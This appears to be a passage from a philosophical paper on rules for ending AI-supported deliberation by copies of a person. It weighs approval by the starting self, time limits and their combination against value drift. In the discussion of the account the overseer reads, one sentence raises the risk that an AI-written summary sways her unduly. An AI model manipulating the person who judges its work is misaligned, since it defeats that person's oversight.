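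Only the approval rule addresses drift. In the table, the starting physician accepts the first ten points of change. At the second review, she sees that the only reason for the change is that she misses her family less, and she refuses the extension. Because the same person judges every extension, small changes cannot add up unnoticed as they can in the chain of daily delegates. The rule is not local in Armstrong's sense, because whether the deliberation continues depends on where it began.

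Requiring the starting physician to approve extensions can prevent her copy from stopping too early only if she must also approve the ending. She could then read that the copy stopped out of loneliness and send her back, perhaps with company. Approval also does not guarantee an end, because a patient starting physician might keep approving extensions for the copy who wavers indefinitely.

The account she reads is another weak point. If the changed physician writes it, it may be very persuasive, and if an AI writes it, an hour of reading could affect her the way Armstrong feared a pleasant conversation could. The starting physician may also be unable to follow reasons that took years to understand. Designers could give her more time to study them, but then she would begin to change too, and someone would have to decide how long her own deliberation should last.

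An overseer could combine all three rules, so that the deliberation would end after two years without change, after a refusal or after ten years, whichever came first. In the example, the physician who settles and the one who gives up would both reach 80 per cent, and the one who drifts would stop at 90. The one who wavers would at least leave the AI with an answer. The combination would not help Gloor's eighteenth-century man. At the first review he would read that his later self was beginning to favour rights for black people, and he would refuse the second year.
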